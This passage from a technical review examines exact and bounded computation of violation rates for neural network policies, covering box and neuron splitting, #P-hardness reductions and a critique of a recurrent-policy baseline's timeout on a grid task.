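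The method was tested on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise drones on avoiding other aircraft. Each network has five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 ReLU units. The table compares the method's bounds for three of the networks with the exact rates computed by an earlier method.

| Network | After 10 seconds | After 1 hour | Exact method | Time for exact method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,3 | 0.17% to 2.92% | 1.12% to 1.75% | 1.43% | 8 h 46 min |
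| 4,9 | 0% to 3.31% | 0.08% to 0.29% | 0.15% | 12 h 21 min |
| 5,8 | 0.90% to 4.13% | 1.97% to 2.57% | 2.20% | 4 h 35 min |

The hardware favours the exact method, since Boetius and colleagues used an old desktop computer without a GPU and took the exact method's times from its own paper. After an hour, the lower and upper bounds for each of the three networks were within 0.7 percentage points of each other. This is enough to show that network 5,8 violates the property more often than network 4,3, which neither method could establish in ten seconds. Ranking policies by violation rate therefore only requires splitting until their ranges no longer overlap.

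The exact method in the table comes from *Scaling #DNN-Verification Tools with Efficient Bound Propagation and Parallel Computing* (Marzari, Roncolato and Farinelli, 2023). It also splits boxes until linear bounds prove each one entirely safe or entirely violating, but it reports a result only at the end. Its predecessor, by Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, ran a complete yes/no verifier twice on each box, once to look for a violation and once to look for a safe point. A box with no violation was entirely safe, and a box with no safe point was entirely violating. A complete verifier never leaves a box undecided because of loose bounds, so it needs fewer splits, but each box takes far longer. On networks with only two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 units, the computation took more than three hours.

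### Splitting by neuron

No finite number of boxes can fill the triangle exactly, because its long side is slanted. For a ReLU network, we can avoid this problem by splitting along the lines where a neuron switches on or off.

The example has one neuron, which switches on at the line h₁ + h₂ = 1. Below this line, r is 0 and the margin is 0.5, so there are no violations. Above it, r is h₁ + h₂ − 1 and the margin is 1.5 − h₁ − h₂. The violations are therefore the states in the unit square where h₁ + h₂ ≥ 1.5, which form exactly the triangle. A single split along this line gives the exact share of 12.5%, which box splitting only approaches.

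In a larger network, fixing which neurons are on makes every quantity a linear function of the hidden state. The conditions are then all linear inequalities:

- the input of each neuron that is on must be at least 0
- the input of each neuron that is off must be at most 0
- every entry of h must stay within the box H
- the margin must be at most 0

The states that satisfy these conditions form a convex polytope, a flat-sided shape such as a convex polygon or a cube. Different on/off patterns give polytopes that overlap at most along their boundaries, so the volume of the violating region is the sum of their volumes. Without the last condition, the polytopes are the network's linear regions, which together fill H. According to *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Simple Polytopes* (2023), a linear region has at most as many faces as the network has neurons, not counting the sides of H.

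We can compute the volume of a polytope by cutting it into simplices, the higher-dimensional equivalents of triangles, and adding up their volumes. A simplex with d + 1 corners has d edges meeting at each corner, and its volume is the absolute value of the determinant of the edges at any one corner, divided by d!. For the triangle in the example, the edges from the top right corner are (−0.5, 0) and (0, −0.5). Their determinant is 0.25, and dividing by 2! = 2 gives a volume of 0.125.

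Finding all the polytopes is harder. N neurons have 2ᴺ on/off patterns, and many of these correspond to no hidden state. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) describes algorithms that start from one region and repeatedly move to its neighbours, so they never consider the empty patterns. But *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (2026) still calls listing every region intractable, and notes that existing methods search only a limited part of the input space.

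A method can also stop before settling every neuron. *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) splits one unstable neuron at a time and uses linear bounds for the rest. These bounds can classify part of a box even when they can't classify all of it. Any state where the upper bound is zero or less must be a violation, and any state where the lower bound is positive must be safe. Each bound therefore cuts the domain along a flat surface, and the volumes of the known violating and known safe regions bound the violating share.

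On the unit square, Zhang and colleagues' rule uses a slope of 1 for the lower line of r. This gives an upper bound of 1.5 − h₁ − h₂ on the margin, which is zero or less exactly on the triangle. The lower bound is (1 − h₁ − h₂)/2, which is zero or less on the upper right half of the square. These bounds place the violating share between 12.5% and 50% before any splitting, whereas the verdict on the whole box was only "undecided". Splitting r closes this gap. Wang and Tsiotras prove that the two bounds always coincide once no unstable neuron remains, so their method reaches an answer after finitely many splits.

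Which kind of split works better depends largely on the number of inputs. Wang and Tsiotras compared their method with that of Boetius and colleagues by checking whether networks behave correctly with a probability of at least 95%, with a limit of two minutes per problem. On ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, box splitting solved 92% of the problems and neuron splitting 48%. On networks that recognise handwritten digits from 784 pixels, box splitting solved 19% and neuron splitting 100%. However, neuron splitting was also slightly ahead on a set of control problems with two to five inputs. No test set had between 6 and 29 inputs, so the comparison provides no direct evidence for a hidden state with 12 entries.

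### What "exact" means

The volume of a box is the product of its side lengths. The pieces that neuron splitting creates have no such formula, and Boetius and colleagues note that integrating over them takes a lot of computation. Wang and Tsiotras mostly avoid this calculation by estimating the probability of each piece from random samples. Their method is exact in theory, but in these experiments its answers are correct only with high confidence, above 99.99% in nearly all cases.

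Box splitting can also give an exact count if the inputs are treated as discrete, as Marzari, Corsi and colleagues do. After enough splits, a box contains a single point and can no longer be undecided. The count is exact for the chosen grid, but the share of points it gives generally differs from the volume. In the unit square, 1,326 of the 10,201 points in steps of 0.01 satisfy h₁ + h₂ ≥ 1.5, which is 13.0%, while the exact area is 12.5%. With steps of 0.1 the share is 17.4%, and with steps of 0.001 it is 12.55%. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues argue that the discrete version loses nothing in practice, because the steps can be as small as the computer's number format allows. They are right about accuracy, but smaller steps also require more splitting along the boundary.

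Another option is to stop splitting when the boxes reach a minimum size, as in ProVe, the verifier behind the results of Corsi and colleagues. Counting the boxes that are still undecided as violations overstates the violation rate, and leaving them out understates it. On the 8×8 division of the unit square, the first choice would give 15.625% and the second 9.375%. A rate from such a method is informative only together with the undecided volume.

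Splitting by neuron does not give an exact volume for the grid agent's GRU either, because its sigmoid and tanh functions stay curved after any split. Wang and Tsiotras can still compute valid bounds for such functions, but their proof that the bounds meet covers only ReLU, and they say it extends to other piecewise-linear functions. Marzari, Roncolato and Farinelli say that their exact count for ReLU networks extends easily to tanh and sigmoid, but only the linear bounds do. The boundary of the violating region becomes curved, and no finite set of boxes or polytopes can fill it exactly.

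Gates multiply quantities that both depend on the hidden state, which can curve the boundary of the violating set. Suppose a state in the unit square is a violation when h₁h₂ is at least 0.5. The boundary is part of a hyperbola, and calculus gives the exact violating share as (1 − ln 2)/2, or about 15.3%. A 4×4 division of the square bounds the share between 6.25% and 25%, and an 8×8 division between 9.4% and 20.3%. There is no such formula for a trained GRU, so one can only keep splitting the boxes until the gap between the bounds is small enough or the boxes shrink to the points of a chosen grid.

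Marzari and Marchesini call the volumes from their linearisation baseline exact, but they give no tolerance or step size. The truly feasible states have zero volume, so the 1.44% that the baseline gave with the exact oracle on the agent's 4×4 grid must be a share of points, or of small regions around them. The result with the learned oracle differs by 0.01 percentage points, which is meaningful only if the error of each figure is smaller than that.

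## Why the exact volume is intractable

Splitting boxes never fully resolves a curved boundary, and splitting N neurons can produce 2ᴺ pieces. Marzari and Marchesini argue that no other algorithm can be fast on every network either, because #RNN-Verification is #P-hard. Their proof turns a logical formula into a network whose violations match the formula's solutions, then treats one step of a recurrent policy as such a network. The theorem is correct for ReLU networks, although the published proof has a gap between counting points and measuring volume. The theorem also implies less about trained policies than the paper suggests.

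### Deciding and counting

Take a formula with three variables, each either true (1) or false (0):

(x₁ or x₂ or x₃) and (not x₁ or not x₂ or x₃)

Each bracket is a clause, and the formula is true if every clause contains at least one true term. The left clause is false only for the assignment 000 and the right clause only for 110, so six of the eight assignments satisfy the formula.

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a formula with three terms per clause has a satisfying assignment. It belongs to NP, the class of yes/no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. For 3-SAT, the proof is a satisfying assignment. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for 3-SAT, and such a method could be adapted to solve every other problem in NP in polynomial time.

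#P is the class of problems that ask how many such proofs exist, which for this formula is 6. A problem is #P-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in #P. Counting is at least as hard as deciding, since any count above zero means "yes", and it can be much harder. For formulas with only two terms per clause, fast algorithms can decide whether a solution exists, but counting the solutions is still #P-hard.

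### From a formula to a network

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) shows how to build a ReLU network from any such formula. If the inputs are 0 or 1, 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃) is 1 when at least one of the three terms is 1, and 0 otherwise. A negated variable enters as 1 − x. The network sums these expressions, one per clause, and the formula is true when the sum equals the number of clauses.

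To match the convention that a margin of zero or less is a violation, we can add up the failed clauses instead:

f(x) = ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − 1)

For the assignment 110, the terms are 0 and 1, so one clause fails and the margin is 1. For 111, both terms are 0, so the input is a violation. A fast method for finding violations would therefore solve 3-SAT.

Marzari, Corsi and colleagues pointed out that in this construction each satisfying assignment corresponds to exactly one violating input. This network has six violating inputs because the formula has six satisfying assignments. Counting a network's violating inputs is therefore as hard as counting a formula's satisfying assignments, which is #P-hard.

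Marzari and Marchesini extend the result to recurrent networks by considering a single time step with a fixed observation, where the policy is a feed-forward network in h. An algorithm for all recurrent policies would have to handle these cases too.

### Points have no volume

The reduction assumes that every input is 0 or 1, but a hidden state can take values in between. On the whole unit cube, the margin above is positive only in two corner pieces, one around 000 and one around 110, each with a volume of 1/6. Violations therefore fill 2/3 of the cube, whereas 3/4 of the assignments satisfy the formula.

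The mismatch can be worse, because the violations can have positive volume even when the formula has no solution. For example, a formula that contains all eight possible clauses on three variables has no solution, because every assignment fails one of them. But at the centre of the cube, the three terms of each clause add up to 1.5, so no clause counts as failed. The violations form an octahedron around the centre that fills 1/6 of the cube.

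Katz and colleagues tried to keep each input x close to 0 or 1 by requiring ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) to lie between 0 and a small number ε. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, showed that this requirement excludes nothing. At x = 2ε, for example, the expression is 0, which is allowed. Sälzer and Lange instead require the distance between x and 1/2 to be exactly 1/2, which is true only for 0 and 1.

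This repairs the proof that finding a violation is NP-hard, but it does not show that computing the volume is hard. Any violating inputs are now isolated points, so their volume is 0 whether or not the formula has a solution, and an algorithm that always returned 0 would be correct for every network of this kind.

A proof about volume needs each solution to produce a region of the same known size. We can achieve this with two additional functions of each input:

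s(x) = ReLU(2x − 1/2) − ReLU(2x − 3/2)

p(x) = ReLU(x − 1/4) − 2 ReLU(x − 1/2) + ReLU(x − 3/4)

The function s maps inputs of at most 1/4 to 0 and inputs of at least 3/4 to 1. The function p is positive between 1/4 and 3/4 and 0 elsewhere. If the clauses use s(x) instead of x, and the margin includes p(x) for every input, a violation requires every input to lie in [0, 1/4] or [3/4, 1] and the rounded inputs to form a satisfying assignment.

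Each solution then produces a cube with sides of 1/4. With n variables, the violating volume is the number of solutions divided by 4ⁿ. In the example, this is 6/64, or about 9.4%. Multiplying the exact volume by 4ⁿ gives the number of solutions, so computing the volume is #P-hard as well.

Another proof does not need formulas at all. Dyer and Frieze (1988), in *On the Complexity of Computing the Volume of a Polyhedron*, proved that computing a polytope's volume from a list of its faces is as hard as computing the permanent of a matrix, a standard #P-hard problem. Suppose the polytope consists of all h that satisfy aᵢ·h ≤ bᵢ for every face i. The margin

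f(h) = Σᵢ ReLU(aᵢ·h − bᵢ)

is 0 inside the polytope and positive outside, so the violating set is the polytope itself. One step of a vanilla ReLU network can compute this margin with one unit per face. A polytope has more faces than dimensions, so the hidden state needs some extra entries that no unit reads, but these do not change the violating share. The theorem therefore holds even for a single step of the simplest recurrent network.

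Hardness results also hold for more restricted networks. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that even the yes/no question is coNP-hard with one hidden layer and one output, on any input set that contains a small ball. Sälzer and Lange prove that finding a violation remains NP-hard when every weight and bias is either 0, a fixed positive number or a fixed negative number.

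### The step to a GRU

All these constructions use ReLU, whereas the grid agent has a GRU. The hardness results still apply to policies with ReLU layers after the GRU. If all the GRU's weights and biases are 0, both gates equal 1/2 and the candidate is 0, so the update halves the hidden state h. The later layers then receive a scaled copy of h and can contain any of the networks above.

Without such layers, the margin is a smooth function of h. Steep sigmoids can approximate the switching of a ReLU, so the problem is probably still hard, but Marzari and Marchesini do not prove this. The exact volume may also be irrational, as in the earlier example, (1 − ln 2)/2. The question would then be how long it takes to compute the volume to a given number of digits.

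### The step to feasible states

The definition of Γ includes only feasible states, but Marzari and Marchesini's proof uses the whole box H. When observations are discrete, H\* has zero volume, so the correct answer under the definition as written is always 0 and is trivial to compute.

The theorem does apply to the baseline's problem, in which a learned classifier determines which states are feasible. The classifier may accept every state, which makes the reference set the whole box. The proof holds for that set, so no algorithm can be fast for every combination of policy and classifier.

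Counting the feasible states is also hard, as is measuring their volume. Suppose an environment shows the agent n random bits, one per step, followed by a fixed observation. A vanilla ReLU network can store the bits by shifting the stored bits by one entry whenever a new one arrives. Its feasible memories then correspond to the 2ⁿ possible bit strings, and the original reduction works without rounding because the history restricts the stored values to 0 and 1. Listing all the histories would take 2ⁿ runs of the network.

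### Worst cases and trained policies

The theorem does not support Marzari and Marchesini's conclusion that computing the exact volume is infeasible "for any non-trivial RNN-based RL policy". If #P-hard problems have no polynomial-time algorithms, then no algorithm is fast on every network, but any number of networks can still be easy. A single split gave the exact share in the one-neuron example of the previous section, and Marzari and Marchesini's baseline finished for policies of width 4 and 8.

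The theorem also concerns growth, so it gives no running time for a particular width. A policy whose margin is a linear function of the hidden state shows the difference. If the hidden state lies in the unit cube and the weights a₁, …, a_d are positive, the share of states with a·h ≤ b is

1/(d! · a₁ ⋯ a_d) · Σᵥ (−1)^|v| · ReLU(b − a·v)ᵈ

where v runs over the 2ᵈ corners of the cube and |v| is the number of ones in v. For the earlier triangle, where violations have h₁ + h₂ ≥ 1.5, the formula gives a safe share of (1.5² − 0.5² − 0.5²)/2 = 0.875, which leaves 12.5% for the violations. Computing this share exactly is #P-hard as the width grows, but at width 12 the sum has only 4,096 terms.

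*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that, even with random noise added to every weight and bias, no exact verifier can have a polynomial expected running time for every base network, unless randomised algorithms can solve all NP problems in polynomial time. The base weights are between −1 and 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005. Under that assumption, the difficulty does not depend on exact coincidences between weights, which training would be unlikely to produce.

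The proof uses formulas with m clauses that either are satisfiable or have at least a tenth of their clauses fail under every assignment. Telling these two cases apart is NP-hard. Soltanalian's network has a maximum output of m/3 for a satisfiable formula and at most 0.3m otherwise, so a threshold halfway between leaves a gap of m/60 on each side. The total effect of the noise also grows in proportion to m, but at this noise level it is smaller than the gap except with probability at most e^(−m/8), so an exact verifier would still give the right answer about the formula.

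The result also applies to exact volumes. If a continuous output exceeds a threshold at one point, it does so in a small region around that point, so checking whether the volume is positive tells us whether the output ever exceeds the threshold. But the base networks are still built from formulas, and Soltanalian does not claim that trained networks are usually hard. The difficulty of trained policies can only be determined by measurement.

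### How the number of boxes grows

A simple model shows why width matters so much for plain box splitting. Dividing each side of a d-dimensional cube into N equal parts gives Nᵈ small boxes. A boundary that stretches across the cube passes through about Nᵈ⁻¹ of them, roughly one for each column of boxes. These boxes stay undecided and fill about 1/N of the cube. Reducing the undecided share to 1% requires N = 100.

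| Hidden width | Undecided boxes at 10% precision | Undecided boxes at 1% precision |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10³ | 10⁶ |
| 8 | 10⁷ | 10¹⁴ |
| 12 | 10¹¹ | 10²² |

A computer that processed a million boxes per second would take one second for 10⁶ boxes, about three years for 10¹⁴, and about 300 million years for 10²². The work per box hardly affects this comparison, because the time needed to compute linear bounds grows only polynomially with width.

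These are order-of-magnitude figures, and a real policy could need far fewer boxes. If the policy's decision depends on only three entries of the hidden state, a good splitting rule can leave the other entries unsplit. A small violating set also has a small boundary. In the triangle example the boundary spans half the square, so only N/2 boxes were undecided.

Other factors increase the number of boxes needed. Loose bounds leave boxes undecided even when the boundary does not pass through them, and the method must also resolve the edge of the feasible set. The precision in the table is also a share of the whole box. If only an eighth of the box is feasible, an undecided share of 1% can change the violation rate among feasible states by about eight percentage points.

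Adding inputs can greatly increase the running time. The exact method of Marzari, Corsi and colleagues took more than three hours on small networks with two inputs. It had not finished after 24 hours on any of three networks with the same hidden layers but five inputs. With their input step of 0.001, the model predicts about a thousand undecided boxes for two inputs and 10¹² for five.

### How the number of activation patterns grows

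Neuron splitting avoids the boxes along a slanted boundary, but it may have to examine many on/off patterns. In a single layer, each neuron switches along a flat surface, and n such surfaces divide a d-dimensional space into at most

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

regions, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n neurons. For 32 neurons, this is about 41,000 regions at width 4, 15 million at width 8 and 460 million at width 12. A second layer of 32 neurons can divide each region again, which roughly squares these limits and gives about 2 × 10¹⁷ at width 12.

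*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) gives a general bound on the number of regions. For a network with d inputs and L hidden layers of at most n neurons each, the number grows no faster than n^(Ld), which is polynomial in n when d and L are fixed. *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* uses this to verify networks with one hidden layer in polynomial time when the number of inputs is fixed. Computing exact volumes is also tractable in this case, since *Volume*, an online survey entry, lists the volume of a single polytope as computable in polynomial time in any fixed dimension.

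However, the dimension appears in the exponent, and Froese and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable in the worst case. Their proof assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed conjecture that 3-SAT requires exponential time. If it holds, no algorithm for deciding whether a network ever has a positive output can be much faster than checking all the network's regions. The limit again applies to computing exact volumes, because a positive volume would show that the network has a positive output somewhere.

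Verification can be hard even with few inputs if the network is very deep. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves that verification is coNP-complete for ReLU networks with a single input between 0 and 1 and only four neurons per layer. Such a network can fold its input interval repeatedly, so the number of regions can grow exponentially with depth.

By these limits, the grid agent's width of 12 could still allow an exact answer for some architectures. One step of a vanilla ReLU network with 12 units and a linear output has at most 2¹² = 4,096 activation patterns. But the agent uses a GRU, which does not have a finite set of linear regions.

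### Approximate volumes and convexity

Each region also contributes a polytope whose exact volume is hard to compute in high dimensions. The method in the previous section cuts the polytope into simplices, and even a cube needs many of them. The standard method splits a d-dimensional cube into d! simplices, one for each ordering of the coordinates. That is 24 at width 4, 40,320 at width 8 and about 479 million at width 12.

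Approximating the volume is much easier. *On the hardness of approximate multivariate integration* (Koutis, 2003) describes a randomised algorithm that Martin Dyer, Alan Frieze and Ravi Kannan published in 1991. It estimates the volume of any convex body in polynomial time, to within a chosen percentage and with a chosen probability of failure. It needs only a way to check whether a given point is inside the body. The algorithm builds a sequence of nested bodies from one of known volume to the target, uses random walks to estimate the factor by which the volume grows at each step, and multiplies the known volume by these factors.

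For a convex violating set, #P-hardness is an obstacle only to exact answers, but efficient approximation requires randomness. Lovász and Simonovits (1993) cite a proof that deterministic algorithms with similar access to the body need exponential time, even for a very rough approximation.

The violating set Γ need not be convex, though. In the rounded version of the three-variable formula, it consists of six separate cubes, and a random walk starting in one cannot reach the others without leaving the set. No other method can avoid the problem in general, because the volume is zero when a formula has no solution and positive when it has one. Any estimate guaranteed to be within a fixed percentage of the true volume, or even within a factor of a million, would distinguish these cases and so solve 3-SAT.

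Koutis proves a similar result for integrals of smooth functions that are positive everywhere, so the difficulty does not depend on volumes of exactly zero. Fast algorithms exist for functions whose logarithm is close to concave, which roughly means they have a single peak. Without this condition, it is NP-hard to approximate the integral even to within a factor that grows exponentially with the number of variables. Choosing a smooth probability distribution over hidden states would therefore not, in general, make it easy to approximate the integral with small relative error.

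These results concern errors relative to the true volume, which can be extremely small. If a formula with 20 variables has exactly one solution, the rounded network's violating set fills 4⁻²⁰ of the box, or about one part in a trillion. If the estimate could be off by 1% of the box's volume, an algorithm could return 0 without finding that solution.

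## The grid-world test of exact volume computation

The worst-case theorems do not give a running time for a hidden width of 12. The evidence that exact volumes are infeasible to compute for the grid agent comes from a single experiment, in which Marzari and Marchesini ran an exact method on policies of width 4, 8 and 12. The method finished on the two smaller tasks and timed out on the largest. However, the wider policies were also tested on larger grids, and the increase in cells alone could explain the timeout.

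### The adapted baseline

The paper uses the exact method as a baseline for the sampling method it proposes. The exact method takes the linear bounds of Ko and colleagues, adds a feasibility oracle and computes the violating volume. Marzari and Marchesini had to add the oracle because existing tools for recurrent networks do not identify feasible hidden states. They used the same learned oracle for both methods, so any difference would come from how each one computes the volume.

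The experiments used ten trained policies per task and a time limit of 45 minutes. They ran on nodes with Intel Xeon E5-2650 processors and 64 GB of memory.

| Grid | Hidden width | Oracle | Time | Average violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 4 | Exact | 223.13 s | 1.44% |
| 4×4 | 4 | Learned | 215.58 s | 1.43% |
| 8×8 | 8 | Learned | 1,050.53 s | 13.01% |
| 16×16 | 12 | Learned | Timeout | None |

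The paper reports average failure rates without their spread. An average of 13.01% could come from ten similar policies, or from one that fails from every feasible state and nine that each fail from about 3% of them. The paper is also slightly unclear about what counts as a failure. The definition concerns a move into an obstacle, but the discussion of the 8×8 results refers to actions that "eventually" lead to a collision, which would require following the agent for several steps.

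### What the description leaves out

Marzari and Marchesini's only description of how the baseline turns linear bounds into a volume is that they "perform an exact quantitative volume estimation". They do not give the splitting rule, the precision at which splitting stops, or the number of boxes or hidden states the baseline checks, and they do not explain how it combines the bounds on the policy with the oracle's output. It is unclear whether each reported time covers one policy or all ten, and one cell or the whole grid.

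Marzari's earlier work with Roncolato and Farinelli is more explicit and includes pseudocode for their exact counter, but the pseudocode has gaps too. One line adds the size of the output range to the total, where the text correctly calls for the size of the input box. The loop also has no minimum box size, so it never ends if the boundary is slanted and the inputs are continuous.

The baseline's code would settle most of these questions, but it does not appear to be public. Marzari's repository, *ProbVerNet*, has branches for reproducing two of his methods for feed-forward networks, but in November 2025, before the paper on recurrent policies came out, it contained nothing for recurrent networks. In May, Marzari (2026, *news 2026*) announced that the AI conference IJCAI had accepted the paper, so the proceedings version may contain more detail. The July survey by Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini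 describes the verification of recurrent policies as an open challenge and reports no new run of the baseline.

In the published results for the 4×4 grid, the baseline took almost the same time with either oracle. An exact oracle for finitely many histories is in effect a list of hidden states, so linear bounds cannot show that it accepts a whole box. The baseline presumably had to query this oracle one hidden state at a time, and the similar running times suggest that it queried the learned oracle in the same way. If so, the result is a share of the tested points, not the exact volume of the region that the classifier accepts.

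The 8×8 result also raises doubts about whether the baseline is exact. The sampling method estimated a rate of 13.37% from about 110,000 accepted states, so its standard error is about 0.1 percentage points. The baseline's 13.01% is 3.5 standard errors lower, and chance would produce a gap that large only about once in 2,000 runs. Either the baseline has an error of a few tenths of a point, or the two figures use different weightings of cells, policies or classifiers.

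The baseline does not seem to count undecided boxes as violations. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues warned that an incomplete verifier can inflate an exact count, and the bounds of Ko and colleagues are incomplete. However, the baseline's rate on the 8×8 grid is lower than the sampling estimate.

### Time per cell

The running time rose by a factor of 4.9 from the 4×4 to the 8×8 grid. The hidden width doubled, but the number of cells also quadrupled, from 16 to 64. If the baseline checks every cell, it took an average of 13.5 seconds per cell on the smaller grid and 16.4 on the larger one. The paper does not report these averages.

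The 16×16 grid has 256 cells. At 16.4 seconds each, they would take about 4,200 seconds, well over the limit of 2,700. Even at 13.5 seconds each, they would take about 3,450. To finish in time, the baseline would have needed less than 10.6 seconds per cell, which is faster than it ran with a hidden width of 4. On this reading, the timeout was to be expected even if the extra width added no computation time.

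The baseline may skip cells that contain an obstacle, but this does not change the projection, because obstacles fill about 20% of every grid. It may also skip cells with no obstacle next to them, since the agent cannot collide there. In that case it is better to count possible collisions, each defined as a free cell and a move from it into a neighbouring obstacle. The three grids have 24, 112 and 480 pairs of neighbouring cells. If obstacles are placed independently with probability 0.2, a pair contains exactly one obstacle with probability 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. This gives about 8, 36 and 154 possible collisions, not counting the outer walls.

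The baseline then took about 28 seconds per possible collision on the 4×4 grid and 29 on the 8×8 grid. Doubling the width would have barely changed the time per check, and the 16×16 grid would have taken about 4,500 seconds.

### If the times are for single cells

The sampling method's running times cast some doubt on this reading. With a million samples, it took 0.027 seconds on the 4×4 grid, 0.021 on the 8×8 and 0.022 on the 16×16. If it had drawn a million samples for every cell, the total time should have grown with the number of cells. The times may therefore be averages per cell, and the baseline's could be too. Or the million samples may have been divided among all the cells. The paper's wording suggests that the times are for the whole grid, since it describes the baseline as needing several minutes "to verify the small 4 × 4 environment".

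If the times are for single cells, the number of cells cannot explain the increase, and the extra width is a more plausible cause. Two measurements are too few to determine how the time grows with width. If the time grows as a power of the width, the exponent is about 2.3, and width 12 would take about 2,650 seconds, just within the limit. If the time grows exponentially, width 12 would take about 5,120 seconds.

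| Assumption | Projected time for the 16×16 grid |
|---|---|
| Same time per cell as on the 4×4 grid | 3,450 s |
| Same time per cell as on the 8×8 grid | 4,200 s |
| Same time per possible collision as on the 8×8 grid | 4,500 s |
| Single cell, growth as a power of the width | 2,650 s |
| Single cell, exponential growth with the width | 5,120 s |

The runtime projected under power growth is so close to the time limit that a run slightly slower than projected would also have timed out. The timeout is therefore little evidence for exponential rather than polynomial growth.

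Even if the times are for single cells, width is only one possible cause of the differences between them. Larger grids also have longer histories, and each task has its own policies and classifier. The violating region differs in size and shape between tasks, which affects how many boxes its boundary crosses.

### Far less growth than box splitting predicts

The simple model of the previous section predicts much faster growth. Going from width 4 to width 8 should multiply the number of undecided boxes by 10,000 if they are to fill at most 10% of the box. The 8×8 grid also has four times as many cells, so the model predicts a running time of about 100 days, but the baseline finished in 17.5 minutes.

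The discrepancy remains even at lower precision. If the method halves every side of the box just once, a boundary that stretches across the box passes through about 8 of the resulting boxes at width 4 and 128 at width 8, a 16-fold increase. The measured increase was only 4.9-fold, even with the extra cells included.

The time needed to bound one box probably changed little. The policies have two hidden layers of 32 units and the classifier has two of 64, regardless of grid size, so the hidden state is a small part of the computation. If the times cover whole grids, the baseline probably checked about as many boxes or points per cell at width 8 as at width 4.

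This may be because the policies' decisions depend on only a few entries of the hidden state, so a good splitting rule can ignore the rest. It may also be because the baseline stops after a fixed number of boxes, or tests a fixed number of hidden states. A fixed number of boxes would keep the running time manageable, but the method would no longer be exact, and its result would usually become less precise as the width grows.

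The speed on the 4×4 grid also suggests that the baseline does not split boxes to high precision. Under the same model, reducing the undecided share to 1% at width 4 takes about a million boxes. At 13.5 seconds per cell, that leaves 13.5 microseconds per box, far too little for Ko and colleagues' method, which runs gradient descent for every bounding plane. The boundary could be much smaller than the model assumes, but the paper reports rates to a hundredth of a percentage point, which would require much greater precision than 1%.

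### Exact counts that took hours

A limit of 45 minutes is short for this kind of problem. Marzari, Roncolato and Farinelli allowed 24 hours, and their exact counter finished on all seven networks they report, but it took more than 45 minutes on each. Three were the aircraft networks described earlier, and the other four were controllers for a robot that navigates by laser readings. The counter took between 3 hours 12 minutes and 4 hours 20 minutes on the three controllers with nine inputs. It took 5 hours 41 minutes on the fourth, which had 13 inputs and two hidden layers of 64 ReLU units.

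The running time also depends heavily on the implementation. These times come from a desktop computer with a consumer GPU, which checked many boxes in parallel using linear bounds. A version with interval arithmetic and no parallel processing did not finish within 24 hours on any of the seven. Even the faster version spent much of its time writing partial results to disk because it ran short of memory.

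However, the network with 13 inputs does not prove that a hidden width of 12 is manageable. In the property for the nine-input networks, each of the seven laser readings varies by at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Only the robot's heading and its distance from the goal vary widely, so most of the splitting may involve just two inputs. By contrast, every entry of the GRU's hidden state can vary over the whole range from −1 to 1. The robot controllers also use only ReLU activations, unlike the GRU, so their boundaries are made of flat pieces.

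In their survey, Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini report another long exact run, which took 6,352 seconds (about 1 hour 46 minutes) to enumerate the unsafe inputs of a feed-forward network on VCAS, an aircraft collision-avoidance task. All the enumeration methods in the survey's comparison table are for feed-forward networks, so the table has no second exact result for a recurrent policy.

A run that times out can also give a partial result. If the baseline splits boxes, its lower and upper bounds after 45 minutes would have shown how far the 16×16 run was from finishing, but Marzari and Marchesini report neither bound.

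### The two-agent task

Marzari and Marchesini also tested their sampling method on a task in which two agents must push a large box to a goal together. Each agent sees only the cell in front of it. The requirement is that both agents choose to push when in position in front of the box. One version of the task uses a 10×10 grid and GRUs of width 16, and the other uses a 20×20 grid and GRUs of width 32.

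They did not run the baseline here, arguing that existing methods for recurrent networks cannot handle cooperating agents directly. But under their definition, the team violates the requirement if at least one agent has a feasible hidden state from which it chooses a wrong action, so the problem can be split by agent. In their survey, Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini say that each agent can be verified independently and in parallel. The baseline could therefore have analysed one agent at a time, using the feasibility classifier that the sampling method had already trained for that agent.

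Checking each agent separately would show whether a violation exists, but not the team's exact failure rate. If one agent fails from 1% of its feasible hidden states and the other from 2%, the team's failure rate is between 2% and 3% under any joint distribution that preserves these two rates. The exact value depends on how often both agents fail at once, and their hidden states may be correlated because the agents share a history.

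Even so, running the baseline on the smaller version would have been informative. Its grid has 100 cells, compared with 256 in the navigation task that timed out, but its GRUs are wider. At 16.4 seconds per cell, 100 cells would take about 27 minutes per agent. The number of checks could be larger, because the state includes the positions of both agents and the box. It could also be much smaller, because the requirement applies only in front of the box. If the baseline had timed out on only a few such states, width would have been a much more likely cause than the number of cells.

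### How much the timeout supports

Marzari and Marchesini attribute the timeout to running time growing rapidly as both the environment and the hidden state get larger. Running time does rise in their measurements, but both sizes increase together, so it is unclear how much each contributes. Testing policies with different hidden-state sizes on the same grid would separate the two effects.

The paper's practical claim, that the baseline is far slower than sampling, is much better supported. The baseline took about 8,000 times as long as drawing a million samples on the 4×4 grid and 50,000 times as long on the 8×8 grid. The paper credits the sampler's speed to parallel execution on a GPU but lists only CPU nodes for the experiments. The hardware may therefore explain part of the gap, but it is unlikely to explain a factor of thousands.

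The claim that exact computation becomes intractable at this size is weaker. If the time per cell stayed the same as on the 8×8 grid, the baseline would have finished the 16×16 grid in about 70 minutes, which is inconvenient for ten policies but not intractable.

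## Estimates and bounds in place of the exact volume

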